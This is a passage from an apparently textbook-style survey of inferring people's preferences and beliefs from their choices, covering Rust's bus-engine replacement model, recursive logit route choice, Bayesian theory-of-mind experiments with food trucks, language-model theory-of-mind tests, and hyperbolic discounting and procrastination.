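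Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops of calculation. The inner loop starts with a guess at the costs and calculates the value of having an engine at each mileage, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The outer loop adjusts the guess to make Zurcher's recorded decisions more probable. As with the toll-road driver, the choices alone don't give amounts in money, so Rust used the company's actual replacement costs to convert his estimates to dollars. Those costs were $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for an older group.

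These estimates offered an explanation for why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though those buses were about 25% more expensive to re-engine. According to the model, he thought their monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 for the older group. Rust had no maintenance bills to check this against. The explanation is plausible, but the model could hardly have explained the early replacements in any other way.

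He also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing a β of 0.9999 with a β of 0. A manager with a β of 0 replaces an engine only if this month's savings justify the expense, so running costs would have to rise very quickly with mileage to explain why he ever replaces one. If we convert Rust's estimates for the newer buses to dollars, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would have to cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. In the forward-looking version, the difference is $225 a month. A manager who looks ahead will pay for a new engine to save that much, because the savings continue for years.

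The forward-looking version also fitted the decisions slightly better. If Zurcher were short-sighted, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the older group. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, later reproduced both the estimates and the tests after resolving some discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data. The difference in fit disappears if running costs can follow any pattern, because the choices alone don't identify β. The argument that Zurcher looked ahead therefore relies mainly on the implausible costs that the short-sighted version requires.

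Zurcher's account also supports the forward-looking version. When Rust asked him which curves best described his decisions, he chose ones where the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles. The forward-looking version produces curves like these, while the short-sighted version's curves rise above 20%.

The company had paid much the same price for engines throughout, so past purchases could not show how a price change would affect demand. Rust used the estimated costs to predict the effect. Both versions predict the same demand at the actual price, but the version with a short-sighted manager predicts a much stronger reaction to price changes. An observer could use either version to match past replacements, but to forecast the effect of a price rise, they would have to decide which was right.

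### Recursive logit

*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes the recursive logit as a special case of the family of models that Rust used, with a choice of road at each junction in place of the monthly choice about an engine. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, put no limit on the possible routes, which are infinite in number because a driver could go round the same block any number of times. They applied the model to recorded routes in a network with more than 7,000 road links.

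Researchers can estimate the weights with Rust's two loops, using the inner loop to calculate each junction's value. This value is the logarithm of the number the taxi program stores for that junction. So recursive logit and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning give the same probabilities if they use the same features and possible routes, and the road network has no chance events. Koch and Dugundji therefore call recursive logit a form of inverse reinforcement learning in *Limitations of Recursive Logit for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bicycle Route Choice*.

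Recursive logit has the same problem with overlapping routes as the taxi model. The 2013 paper proposed an extra feature, *link size*, to correct the utilities of routes that share roads. Mai and colleagues instead let the amount of randomness differ from road to road, so three equally good routes no longer need to have equal probabilities.

Another limitation is that the model assumes only the traveller's current position affects her next turn. Tran and colleagues note that this assumption fails for someone who is following a habitual plan or remembers something from earlier in the trip. A driver who has just sat in a traffic jam may pay for a toll road she would normally avoid, but the model makes the same prediction for her as for anyone else at the same junction.

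### Danish drivers in 2024 and 2025

*Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole Danish national road network, which has 98,503 links when each direction is counted separately. The data are 18,019 weekday trips by 574 people that a smartphone app recorded during a road-pricing experiment, in periods when normal conditions applied. The average trip was 14.7 kilometres and took 19 minutes. The features included distance, junctions and travel times that varied with the time of day.

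Their model can give a bad enough road a probability of exactly zero, whereas softmax gives even an absurd detour a small chance. It treats a driver as if she could divide one trip among several routes, with a penalty for putting too much of it on any one road. Her real route is then a random draw from that division, in which clearly unsuitable roads get no share.

The zeros cause difficulties for the usual method of estimation because the probability of the whole data set becomes zero if one person takes a road that the model has excluded. The method failed in every simulation with 10,000 trips or more. Fosgerau and colleagues instead predict how each trip would be divided among the roads, use the difference between that prediction and the recorded route to correct the weights, and repeat until the weights settle.

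In some cases, no number of trips would be enough to infer how drivers weigh time against distance. If travel time is proportional to distance on every route, the observer can't separate the two weights, just as she couldn't separate time from money when both doubled. And if each trip has only one reasonable route, drivers never have to trade time for distance.

Repeated trips by the same driver add less evidence than the same number of independent trips. The researchers simulated 500 drivers who each took one habitual route 20 times. The estimated weights were right on average. But when they calculated 95% confidence intervals as if every trip were independent, the intervals contained the true weight only about a third of the time. When they grouped the trips by driver, this rose to between 93% and 94%. The people in the Danish data made about 31 trips each, so if many of them were repeating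 a habitual route, an observer who treated each trip as separate evidence would be far too confident about the weights.

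## Inferring false beliefs together with preferences

The models of taxi drivers and commuters assume that everyone knows the road network. Someone who doesn't know what is round the next corner has to act on a guess, so an observer inferring her preferences has to infer that guess too.

Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gives the example of Harold, a student who walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was shut and needed the book badly enough to check anyway. If he arrives holding a book that is due back tomorrow, he may have known it was shut and come to use the night drop box.

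### Acting on a belief

In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in. A *partially observable Markov decision process* drops that assumption and adds a list of possible observations, with the probability of each in each state. The agent acts on its belief b about which state it is in.

Suppose a student is looking for lunch and can't yet see one of the places where food trucks park. He gives an 80% chance to the Mexican truck being there, 10% to the Lebanese truck and 10% to the place being empty. When he gets a view of it, he updates each possibility w with Bayes' rule:

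new b(w) ∝ P(what he sees | w, where he is) × old b(w)

If he sees the Lebanese truck, its probability rises to 1. If people overlook a parked truck one time in ten and he sees an empty place, multiplying each prior probability by the chance of seeing an empty place gives 0.08, 0.01 and 0.10. He should then give the Mexican truck a probability of 0.42, the Lebanese truck 0.05 and the empty place 0.53.

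To choose an action, he uses the same recursive formula as before, with his belief in place of the state:

EU(b, a) = average of U(s, a) over the states he thinks possible + average of EU(b′, a′)

Here b′ is the belief he will have after acting and observing. Since he can act on what he learns, it may be worth walking somewhere just to look.

The observer applies Bayes' rule to the walk as before and gets a joint posterior P(U, b₀ | walk) over the student's utilities U and his initial belief b₀. She has to infer b₀, but she can calculate each later belief from the one before it and what the student saw in between. She therefore has to track what he could see at every step, or she will judge his later actions against the wrong beliefs.

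### The student who turned back

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people make this inference. In their scenario, three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit a campus with only two parking places. As a student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near place, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

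People who watch this infer that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears. He showed that he hoped for something better by passing the Korean truck. He then rejected the Lebanese truck, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican one.

We can calculate how strong this evidence is with some invented numbers. The student has reached the Korean truck. Two steps further on is a corner from which he will be able to see the far parking place, which is another two steps away. Each step reduces his utility by 1, and α is 1. He values Mexican food at 20, Korean at 10 and Lebanese at 0, and he has the 80%, 10% and 10% beliefs described above.

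Eating at the Korean truck now gives him 10. If he walks to the corner, he loses 2, and he can then go on to the Mexican truck for 20 − 2 = 18 if it is there, or return to the Korean truck for 10 − 2 = 8 if it isn't. Looking is therefore worth −2 + 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 8 = 14, and he looks with probability 0.98.

The table compares him with three other students. The second has the same numbers with Mexican and Lebanese swapped. The third shares the first student's tastes but gives the Mexican truck only a 10% chance. The fourth values Korean food at 20, Mexican at 10 and Lebanese at 0, and expects the Mexican truck. The last two columns assume equal priors.

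| Student | Goes to look | Turns back from the Lebanese truck | Posterior after he looks | Posterior after he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican best and expects it | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Likes Lebanese best and expects it | 0.98 | below 0.001 | 0.48 | below 0.001 |
| Likes Mexican best but doubts it is there | 0.05 | above 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Likes Korean best | 0.02 | above 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

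The observer can tell that he probably hopes for one of the two trucks he can't see when he goes to look, and she can tell which one it is when he turns back.

Now suppose she forgets about the building and assumes that he could see the far place all along, and so knew that the Mexican truck wasn't there. A student who prefers Korean food to Lebanese would gain nothing by walking to the corner and back, and would do it about 2% of the time however much he liked Mexican food. The observer would have to call the walk a mistake, and would learn nothing about which truck he was looking for.

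An observer may also be unsure what the agent could see. In *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference*, Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024) present a model that infers this together with the agent's preferences and knowledge. They note that even infants understand that other people may see only part of the world.

### What people inferred

In the first experiment, 16 people at MIT watched short animations of students walking to lunch. The researchers varied the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and whether the far place was empty. Each animation shaded the areas the student couldn't see. After each one, the participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far place before he set off. Each animation showed a new student so that participants wouldn't carry over what they had learned about the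 last one.

The researchers correlated the average ratings with the predictions of four models across 73 scenarios. The *full model* infers utilities and beliefs jointly. In the *true-belief model*, the student knows where every truck is. In the *no-cost model*, walking does not reduce his utility. The *motion rule* adds up cues such as how far he moved towards each truck, without modelling his mind. It uses ten weights that the researchers fitted to the ratings.

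| Model | What he likes | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True-belief model | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No-cost model | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion rule | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The true-belief model can predict some of the ratings of what the student likes, because people often walk to the truck they want. The no-cost model can't predict the belief ratings because, if walking takes no effort, the student may as well look behind the building whatever he expects to find there.

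The motion rule predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did, although the rule's predictions fell mostly into two clusters with little variation inside each. The belief ratings alone therefore don't show that people reason about the student's mind. The evidence for that comes from the ratings of what he likes, where the rule did worst.

The 0.91 for preferences is less impressive than it looks, because the 73 scenarios belong to only seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back from the far one. People's ratings of what the student liked hardly varied within a type, and the model's predictions for individual scenarios explained nothing more once the type was known. So the model correctly predicted seven patterns of preference, which is much easier than predicting 73 separate ones.

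These figures exclude five further scenarios because no combination of tastes and beliefs would make the student's path in them sensible. The figures therefore don't measure how well the model describes people's judgments of odd behaviour.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published an earlier version of the study in 2011. When Baker reported it in his thesis, he used only the 54 scenarios in which the student finished his walk, because many participants found the interrupted ones confusing. The correlations were 0.90 for preferences and 0.76 for beliefs. A model in which the student never updates his initial belief had correlations of only 0.61 and 0.39. The number of participants and the mix of men and women match those in the 2017 paper, so the two sets of figures probably come from the same people and don't count as a replication.

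### Why beliefs are harder to infer

When someone reaches for a glass, her movement shows what she wants more directly than what she thinks is in the glass. Baker connects this difference with child development. Children can infer goals from actions at five months, but they show only a rudimentary grasp of false beliefs at about eighteen months and a firm one at about four years.

The food truck calculation shows another reason. A fifth student might value Mexican food at 90 but give the truck only a 10% chance of being there. For him, looking is worth −2 + 0.1 × 88 + 0.9 × 8 = 14, the same as for the first student. Both go to look with probability 0.98, and both turn back from the Lebanese truck. The observer can be confident that the student likes Mexican food best, since that is true of both, but she can't tell whether he expected to find it. Harold's trip to the library was ambiguous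 in the same way.

Small changes to the scene can separate the two. Suppose the corner is five steps past the Korean truck instead of two. The first student now goes to look with probability 0.60 and the fifth with probability 0.15, because the fifth expects to have to walk back. If the student goes, the observer should think it about four times as likely that he expected the Mexican truck. Her conclusion about which food he likes best stays the same.

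Moving a wall or a starting point changed people's judgments of belief much more than their judgments of preference. The model's predictions within each type of scenario also varied about three times as much for beliefs as for preferences. The correlation for beliefs is therefore lower partly because judgments that change from one scene to the next are harder to predict.

### Using someone's walk to learn about the world

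An observer who knows what a person likes can work out from his route what he saw. Baker and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 176 people online. This time the participants knew the agent's tastes but couldn't see the food carts. The agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The three carts stood in halls to the north, west and east, and the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed.

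On one path, the agent looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and returns to the north hall to eat. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart was in the west and closed, and the Colombian cart was in the east. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, he would have gone on to the east hall to look for the Afghani cart, his favourite. He stopped searching because he had already found it closed.

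The full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91 over 19 paths, compared with 0.63 for the true-belief model, 0.46 for the no-cost model and 0.61 for the motion rule. The motion rule did well on beliefs in the first experiment, but here the researchers had to fit a new set of 48 weights for it, and it still did much worse. The full model used the same theory of the agent in both experiments, which is better evidence for it than either correlation alone.

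People also seem to judge in advance whether watching someone will be useful. In a game from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players had to find out which of several wizards held an amulet. Each turn, they could pay a little to watch another player take a step, or pay more to take a step themselves. They knew the other player had been told where the amulet was, but they didn't know which treasure that player wanted.

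On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, until about when the other player's turn identified the wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, people watched for 7 steps. On another map, people stopped watching early, once they could see that the other player was heading for a treasure that didn't require the amulet. The predictions of a model that infers the other player's goal and weighs the downsides of watching against those of searching correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched.

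### Choices made to learn

The student walked round the building to learn something he could use straight away. Some choices are worthwhile only if the person has time left to use what they learn, so what we can infer from those choices depends on how much time the person has.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes someone who chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives him chocolate. The second gives him either champagne every time or nothing every time, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that it gives nothing. Champagne has a utility of 20 for him. He takes the chocolate on his first turn, and an observer wants to know how much he likes chocolate.

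Let c be the value of chocolate, p the chance he gives to champagne, and n the number of turns he has. If he always takes chocolate, he gets nc. If he tries the second option first, he gets 20n with probability p. Otherwise he gets nothing on that turn and chocolate on the rest, which is worth (n − 1)c. If c is below 20, trying is better when

n > c/(20 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.3 and only one turn, he should take the chocolate if it is worth more than 6. With two turns, it has to be worth more than 9.2, and with ten turns more than 16.2. The more turns he has, the more he gives up by not finding out about the champagne, so the more he must like chocolate if he doesn't try.

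The textbook's observer starts by giving equal probability to 21 possible values of chocolate, the whole numbers from 0 to 19 plus 25, which average 10.2. If she assumes that he plans perfectly, seeing him take the chocolate raises her average to 15.5 when he has two turns and to 19.8 when he has ten.

But he may be short-sighted. If he considers only the next turn, he takes the chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many turns remain. If the observer initially thinks he is equally likely to plan perfectly or to look only one turn ahead, her average for chocolate is 14.4 with two turns and 14.9 with ten. The extra turns mainly make her more confident that he is short-sighted, raising the probability from 0.57 to 0.78. The textbook compares a wider range of planning horizons and finds the same divergence between an observer who assumes perfect planning and one who doesn't.

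He may also be more pessimistic than the observer thinks. In the textbook's example, she knows that he thinks the chance of champagne is 30%. If he actually thinks it is 5%, then with ten turns he would take any chocolate worth more than 6.9, and an observer who assumed 30% would greatly overestimate how much he likes the chocolate.

She could learn more by watching him in several sessions of different lengths, each with a new option. A short-sighted person who values chocolate at 10 never tries the new option, even with a thousand turns, while a far-sighted person tries it if the session is long enough. So if he tries it in long sessions but not in short ones, he is probably looking ahead.

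However, this wouldn't distinguish a strong liking for chocolate from pessimism. Someone who values chocolate at 16 and gives champagne a 30% chance would try the second option with ten turns but not with eight. So would someone who values chocolate at 10 and gives champagne a 10% chance. Different combinations of taste and belief fit the same choices here, as they did when Tom chose a restaurant for its pizza. To separate them, the observer could offer the person a choice where he knows exactly what he will get, such as chocolate or a half-glass of champagne.

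The same structure is common in everyday life. A person who always orders the same dish may love it, expect little of the rest of the menu, or not think about how often she will be back. If she is leaving town tomorrow, we can infer little from her order about how she would choose if she lived next door.

All of these calculations assume that people remember what they have learned. The textbook points out that someone exploring a large city for the first time will forget where most of the restaurants are, and may take an inefficient route a few days later. An observer who assumes perfect memory might look for a preference to explain that route, when the person had forgotten a shorter one.

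### Mistaken beliefs about how actions work

The students were wrong about where things were. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do, and these mistakes may last longer because a single look doesn't correct them.

Suppose a hiker can take a short path with utility −1 or a long one with utility −3. Slipping on the short path would lower her utility by another 10. The real chance of a slip is 1%, and if she knows this, she takes the long path 13% of the time, with α = 1. If she thinks the chance is 40%, she expects a utility of −5 from the short path and takes the long one 88% of the time.

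An observer who assumes that the hiker knows the real chance could explain this only by supposing that she likes something about the long path, such as a view worth 3.9 to her. Adding a handrail that makes slipping impossible would help tell the two explanations apart. A hiker who was afraid of slipping would then take the long path only 12% of the time, whereas one who enjoys the view would still take it 87% of the time.

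In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine proposed a way to infer false beliefs about how the world works. Their method assumes that a person's actions are nearly the best ones for the world as she believes it works, even if they are poor in the real world. It first uses her actions in tasks with known goals to infer how she believes the world responds to what she does. It can then use those beliefs to infer what she wants in a task whose goal is unknown. The known goals are essential because strange preferences could otherwise explain her actions just as well as strange beliefs could.

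They tested the idea with 12 people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft. Most found the controls unintuitive and played badly. The program learned the physics under which their play would have made sense, inferred the intended effect of each key press, and replaced it with one that would have that effect in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. The improvement suggests that the program had learned something true about what players were trying to do, but it doesn't prove that they held exactly the beliefs the program attributed to them.

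Neuroscientists use a related method, called *inverse rational control*, to study animals that forage for food they can't see. The animal may have mistaken assumptions about how often food appears, but the researchers assume that it does as well as it can given those assumptions. They search for the combination of assumptions and rewards that makes the animal's actions most probable, and then reconstruct what the animal believed at each moment. They can then look for signs of those beliefs in recordings of brain activity.

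For example, suppose a box refills with food at random, and checking it takes an animal 1 unit of effort. One animal assumes a 10% chance of a refill each minute and values the food at 2 units of effort. Another assumes a 20% chance and values it at 1.3. If each considers only its next visit, both will first find the box worth checking after seven minutes, so we can't tell them apart by the usual gap between their visits.

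The two animals behave differently after a long absence. An hour after the last visit, both are almost certain that the box is full, so only the value of the food matters. The first animal expects to gain 1 and goes to the box 73% of the time, while the second expects to gain 0.3 and goes 57% of the time. Once the researcher knows what the food is worth to an animal, she can use its behaviour after shorter gaps to work out how fast it believes the box refills.

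Researchers first tried the method on a simulated forager that planned the way the method assumes. This test can show that the calculation works. But a real animal might follow a simpler rule, such as checking the box every seven minutes, and the method would still assign it a set of beliefs.

### Language models

Scenarios with food trucks or feeding boxes involve only a few possible beliefs, which a program can list in advance. In an ordinary home, a person might be looking for any of dozens of objects in any of dozens of places. Language models can interpret descriptions of such scenes without anyone listing the possibilities, so researchers have tested whether the models can also infer what the person wants and believes.

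Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *MMToM-QA*, a test based on 134 videos of simulated people searching for things at home. Half of its 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. Each question comes with a video clip, a written description and two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

Many of the questions give either a person's goal or their belief and ask about the other. In one example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains crisps, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? The better answer is yes, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it. A system that answered from what is actually in the cabinet would get this wrong, just as the true-belief model did with the food trucks.

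Other questions depend on earlier steps. Charles passes the fridge without opening it and goes on searching the kitchen cabinets. If he wants salmon, he probably thinks there is none in the fridge. Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of crisps and closes it without taking them, so she is probably looking for something else.

GPT-4 made large and systematic errors in the tests and did worse than people. Jin and colleagues also built a system that combines a language model with inverse planning. It turns the video and text into a list of objects, places and actions. For each possible answer, a smaller language model estimates how probable the person's actions would be if she had that goal and that belief. The system then uses Bayes' rule to compare the answers. It did significantly better than GPT-4 and the other models.

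Some of the combined system's advantage over GPT-4 may come from knowing the simulated people's habits rather than from inverse planning. Its language model had been trained on records of household activity, and the researchers supplied 1,000 training videos generated by the same procedure as the test. GPT-4 had to answer without having seen how these people behave.

These results are for language models from early 2024. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so GPT-4's errors are poor evidence of how well current models infer beliefs and goals. AutoToM, the 2025 system that chooses which mental states to include for each question, also combines language models with Bayesian inference. To tell whether a newer model can infer beliefs and goals together without that addition, we would need separate scores for false-belief questions, because a model can answer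 many of the other questions correctly by assuming that everyone knows where everything is.

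## Temptation and delay: inferring preferences from inconsistent people

Someone who knows every restaurant in town may set out for the cafe and end up eating a donut. If she does this week after week, false beliefs and random error don't explain it well, because she knows what is open and her lapses are so regular. She may want the cafe when both meals are far away and the donut when it is next door. To work out which meal she prefers, an observer needs a model of how much she values a meal as she gets closer to it.

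### Discounting

Most people would rather have a good thing sooner than later. We can represent this by multiplying a reward's utility by a *discount factor* that shrinks as the delay grows. Under *exponential discounting*, each extra day reduces the value by the same proportion. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives an example in which that proportion is 5%. Today, $100 in 30 days is worth about $21 and $110 in 31 days is worth about $22. When the 30th day comes, they are worth $100 and about $105. The ratio between them is the same, so the person still prefers the $110.

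*Hyperbolic discounting* multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, the values are as follows.

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Now or tomorrow | 100 | 55 |
| In 30 days or 31 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |

A month ahead, she prefers to wait the extra day for $110, but when the 30th day arrives, she takes the $100. She switches because one day's delay halves the value of an immediate reward but reduces the value of a reward 30 days away by only 3%. With this k, she changes her mind when the $100 is nine days away, and she would change it at some point with any k above 0.1.

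Money is a convenient illustration of these theories but a poor test of them. Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice* that the theories concern pleasures and pains, not payments. Someone with savings can buy lunch today whichever payment she picks, so she might as well take the $110. In the experiments in *How Soon is Now?*, people did discount later payments by an extra 8% to 10%, but only when the alternative was cash immediately after the session. Food and effort are better tests because someone who chooses a lunch for tomorrow can't eat it today.

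### Alice and Beth

A hyperbolic discounter's choices also depend on how she expects to choose later. A *naive* agent assumes that she will keep weighing rewards as she does now. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts that she will change her mind. If the choice between the $100 and the $110 were to be made on the 30th day, a sophisticated agent would pay a little today to commit herself to the $110. A naive agent would see no reason to pay, and would end up taking the $100.

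Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walkers who have similar preferences. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short road but goes into the donut branch on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes the long road and eats at the cafe. Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she wanted. If she wanted a donut, an identical branch was nearer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have walked on.

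In their model, each restaurant has an immediate utility, which the walker gets on arrival, and a delayed utility, which she gets one step later. This lets a meal be tempting without being good overall. For example, suppose a donut gives 10 on arrival and −8 afterwards, and the cafe gives 0 on arrival and 10 afterwards. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 10 and the donut 2. With k = 1 per step and no penalty for walking, both women value their options like this:

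| Option | Value at the start | Value at the corner by the far donut branch |
|---|---|---|
| Near donut branch | 0.67 | |
| Far donut branch | 0.52 | 2.33 |
| Cafe, short road | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Cafe, long road | 0.91 | |

The far branch is five steps from the start, so its value at the start is 10/6 − 8/7 = 0.52. At the corner, one step from the branch's door, the same donut is worth 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33.

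To plan, each woman uses the expected utility formula with a delay d added:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

They differ only in how they predict a′, the next action. Alice imagines choosing at the corner with the delays she sees from the start, so she compares 0.52 with 1.11 and expects to walk past. Beth resets the delay to zero when she imagines being there, so she compares 2.33 with 2.00 and expects to give in. She therefore expects the short road to lead to a donut worth 0.52, which makes the long road, at 0.91, her best option.

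If roadworks closed the long road, both women would eat donuts, but at different branches. Beth would go straight to the near branch, since she expects a donut either way. Alice would still set out for the cafe but stop at the far branch. An observer who recorded only what they ate would miss this difference.

Beth's detour also limits how much she can value the cafe. With the donut's utilities and k fixed, she takes the long road only if the cafe's delayed utility is between 8.1 and 11.7. If it were higher, she would trust herself to walk past the donuts, and if it were lower, she would settle for one. With k = 2 the range is 9.2 to 15.6, and with k = 0.5 it is 6.7 to 8.0. A strong liking for the cafe fits the detour only if Beth also discounts steeply, so the observer can't infer the utility and the discounting separately.

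Delay is measured in steps in this example, whereas for the $100 it was measured in days. With k = 1 per day, a five-minute walk would reduce a reward's value by about 0.3%, and Alice would hardly notice the difference between a donut at the door and one across town. The model can explain her lapse only if she discounts very steeply over minutes. Ericson and Laibson list how soon "now" ends, and how fast value declines after it, among the field's open questions.

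### Temptation or a false belief

To infer all this from a walk, Evans and colleagues added k to the observer's guess θ, along with whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. The guess already included utilities, beliefs and noise. They gave every value within set limits the same prior probability, and Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over all these quantities.

If the observer knows that Alice has accurate beliefs and that the two donut branches are identical, her walk has two main explanations. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

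Beth's walk is more ambiguous if the observer doesn't know what she believed, because the long road passes the closed noodle shop and she may have been heading there. In the posterior, her belief and her liking for noodles depend on each other. The walk fits best with a strong liking for noodles if she was fairly sure the shop was open, but if she knew it was shut, the walk is equally probable however much she likes them.

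The observer can compare the two explanations by asking what share of possible preferences would produce the walk under each. If the cafe's delayed utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, a sophisticated walker with k = 1 would take the detour for only 18% of those values. A walker who doesn't discount and wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open would make the same walk whenever she likes noodles better than the cafe and the cafe better than donuts. If the utility of noodles can also be anywhere from 0 to 20, this happens about 41% of the time. So if the two explanations were equally likely before the observer saw the walk, the false belief is now more than twice as likely as the discounting.

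A second walk would help distinguish Beth from the noodle-seeker. Once the noodle-seeker has seen that the shop is closed, she takes the short road, while Beth takes the long one again. A second walk wouldn't distinguish Alice from someone who prefers the far branch's donuts, because both would go back there. But if the cafe closed for the day and both knew it, Alice would go to the near branch and the other walker would still go to the far one.

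The observer should also hesitate before treating a detour as self-control. Ericson and Laibson note that people rarely buy pure commitment in markets, and usually pay little for it even in experiments that measure demand for it. This is a reason for a low prior on walkers like Beth. They also describe temptation models in which a person's preferences never change. In such a model, Beth might avoid the donut shop because resisting is unpleasant, even though she would have resisted if she had walked past.

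### What people made of the walks

Evans and colleagues had no real walkers whose preferences they could check, so they compared their model's inferences with the judgments of ordinary people. They assumed that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and scored four explanations for it from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker was well informed and had already chosen the cafe twice. The explanations came from the most common answers in a pilot study, where people wrote their own. The group that saw Alice's walk gave the highest score to being tempted by the donuts, ahead of wanting variety, preferring donuts and finding the cafe too far. The group that saw Beth's walk gave the highest score to avoiding temptation, ahead of wanting variety, liking the walk and wanting to try the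 noodle shop.

Participants in the second experiment got no such background. Forty people explained Beth's walk in their own words, and another 31 explained Alice's. The researchers sorted the answers into types and matched each type to a condition in the model. For instance, "He didn't know about the closer branch" became a probability below 0.15 that the near branch was open. For each walk, the people and the model ranked the same three types of explanation highest.

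The model and the people both rank temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. The model does so because a walker is tempted in this way only if their utilities fall in a narrow range, as in the comparison between Beth and the noodle-seeker. People may have ranked it lower for the same reason, or they may just have thought of temptation less readily. We can't tell which from their written answers.

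In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same man eat donuts twice and make Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, and Evans and colleagues report that this rose when they made high noise less likely in the prior. Without discounting, the model had to treat the detour as an error, which made its prediction of what he would do next uncertain.

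The paper describes the 54% of people who chose the cafe as a majority, and gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. That interval already includes 50%, and it is too narrow for a sample of 50. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), and √(0.54 × 0.46/50) = 0.07, so 7 points is only one standard error. A 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%. If all 50 people had answered by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 27 choosing the cafe would be about one in three.

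The result is therefore consistent with people reasoning about temptation, but also with people guessing. It counts against the theory that everyone infers preferences by counting meals, since nearly all of them should then have said donuts. The closeness of 54% and 0.59 adds little evidence for the model, because the two numbers measure different things. If each person had given the cafe a probability of 0.59 and then named the more likely option, all 50 would have said the cafe.

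When Evans and colleagues report that someone "prefers" the cafe, they mean that it has the higher utility before discounting. That is a reasonable description of a man who walks further to avoid donuts, but less obviously right for Alice, who shows no sign of regret. Ericson and Laibson avoid the common term "present bias" for this whole class of behaviour because "bias" implies a mistake.

### Work left until the last day

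A person who puts off a task also produces a trajectory, with one choice a day. In the textbook's example, the task has a deadline, and each day she can wait or work. Working takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward arrives the next day. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The observer watches her wait for eight days and then work on the last possible day.

If the reward is 6 and she doesn't discount, she should work on the first day, for a total of 5, because waiting a day would give her 4.9. If she is a naive discounter with k = 4, working today takes the full unit of effort for a reward worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her now, a gain of 0.2. Working tomorrow takes effort that counts as only 0.2 now, for a reward worth 5.9/9 = 0.66, a gain of 0.46. She decides to work tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day until the last. By then the reward has shrunk to 5.2, which is worth 1.04 to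 her, and the alternative is to get nothing, so she works for a gain of 0.04.

The observer doesn't know the reward, the discounting or the noise. She considers eight possible rewards, from 0.5 to 8, and five levels of noise. The textbook compares two models. In the *optimal model*, k is 0. In the *discounting model*, k can be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and anyone who discounts is naive.

When two days are left and the task is still undone, the optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do it at the last minute. Under this model, anyone who valued the reward more than the effort would have done the task at once, so the model infers that the reward is only 0.5, too little to justify the effort. Most of us would be less sure, because we have met people who file their taxes just before the deadline.

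Under the discounting model, the probability is about 0.2. We can roughly reproduce this by ignoring noise and counting. In 16 of the 40 combinations of reward and k, she waits every day until the last, and in 4 of those 16, or a quarter, she then does the work. The other 12 include cases where the reward isn't worth the effort and cases where she discounts so steeply that she won't work even when it's her last chance.

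When she does the work on the final day, the optimal model's average estimate of the reward, under the textbook's priors, jumps from about 0.5 to between 4 and 5. The model also implies that she acts almost at random, because she passed up a good option eight times. An observer who believed this would expect her to finish her next task within a few days, since someone choosing at random would soon choose to work.

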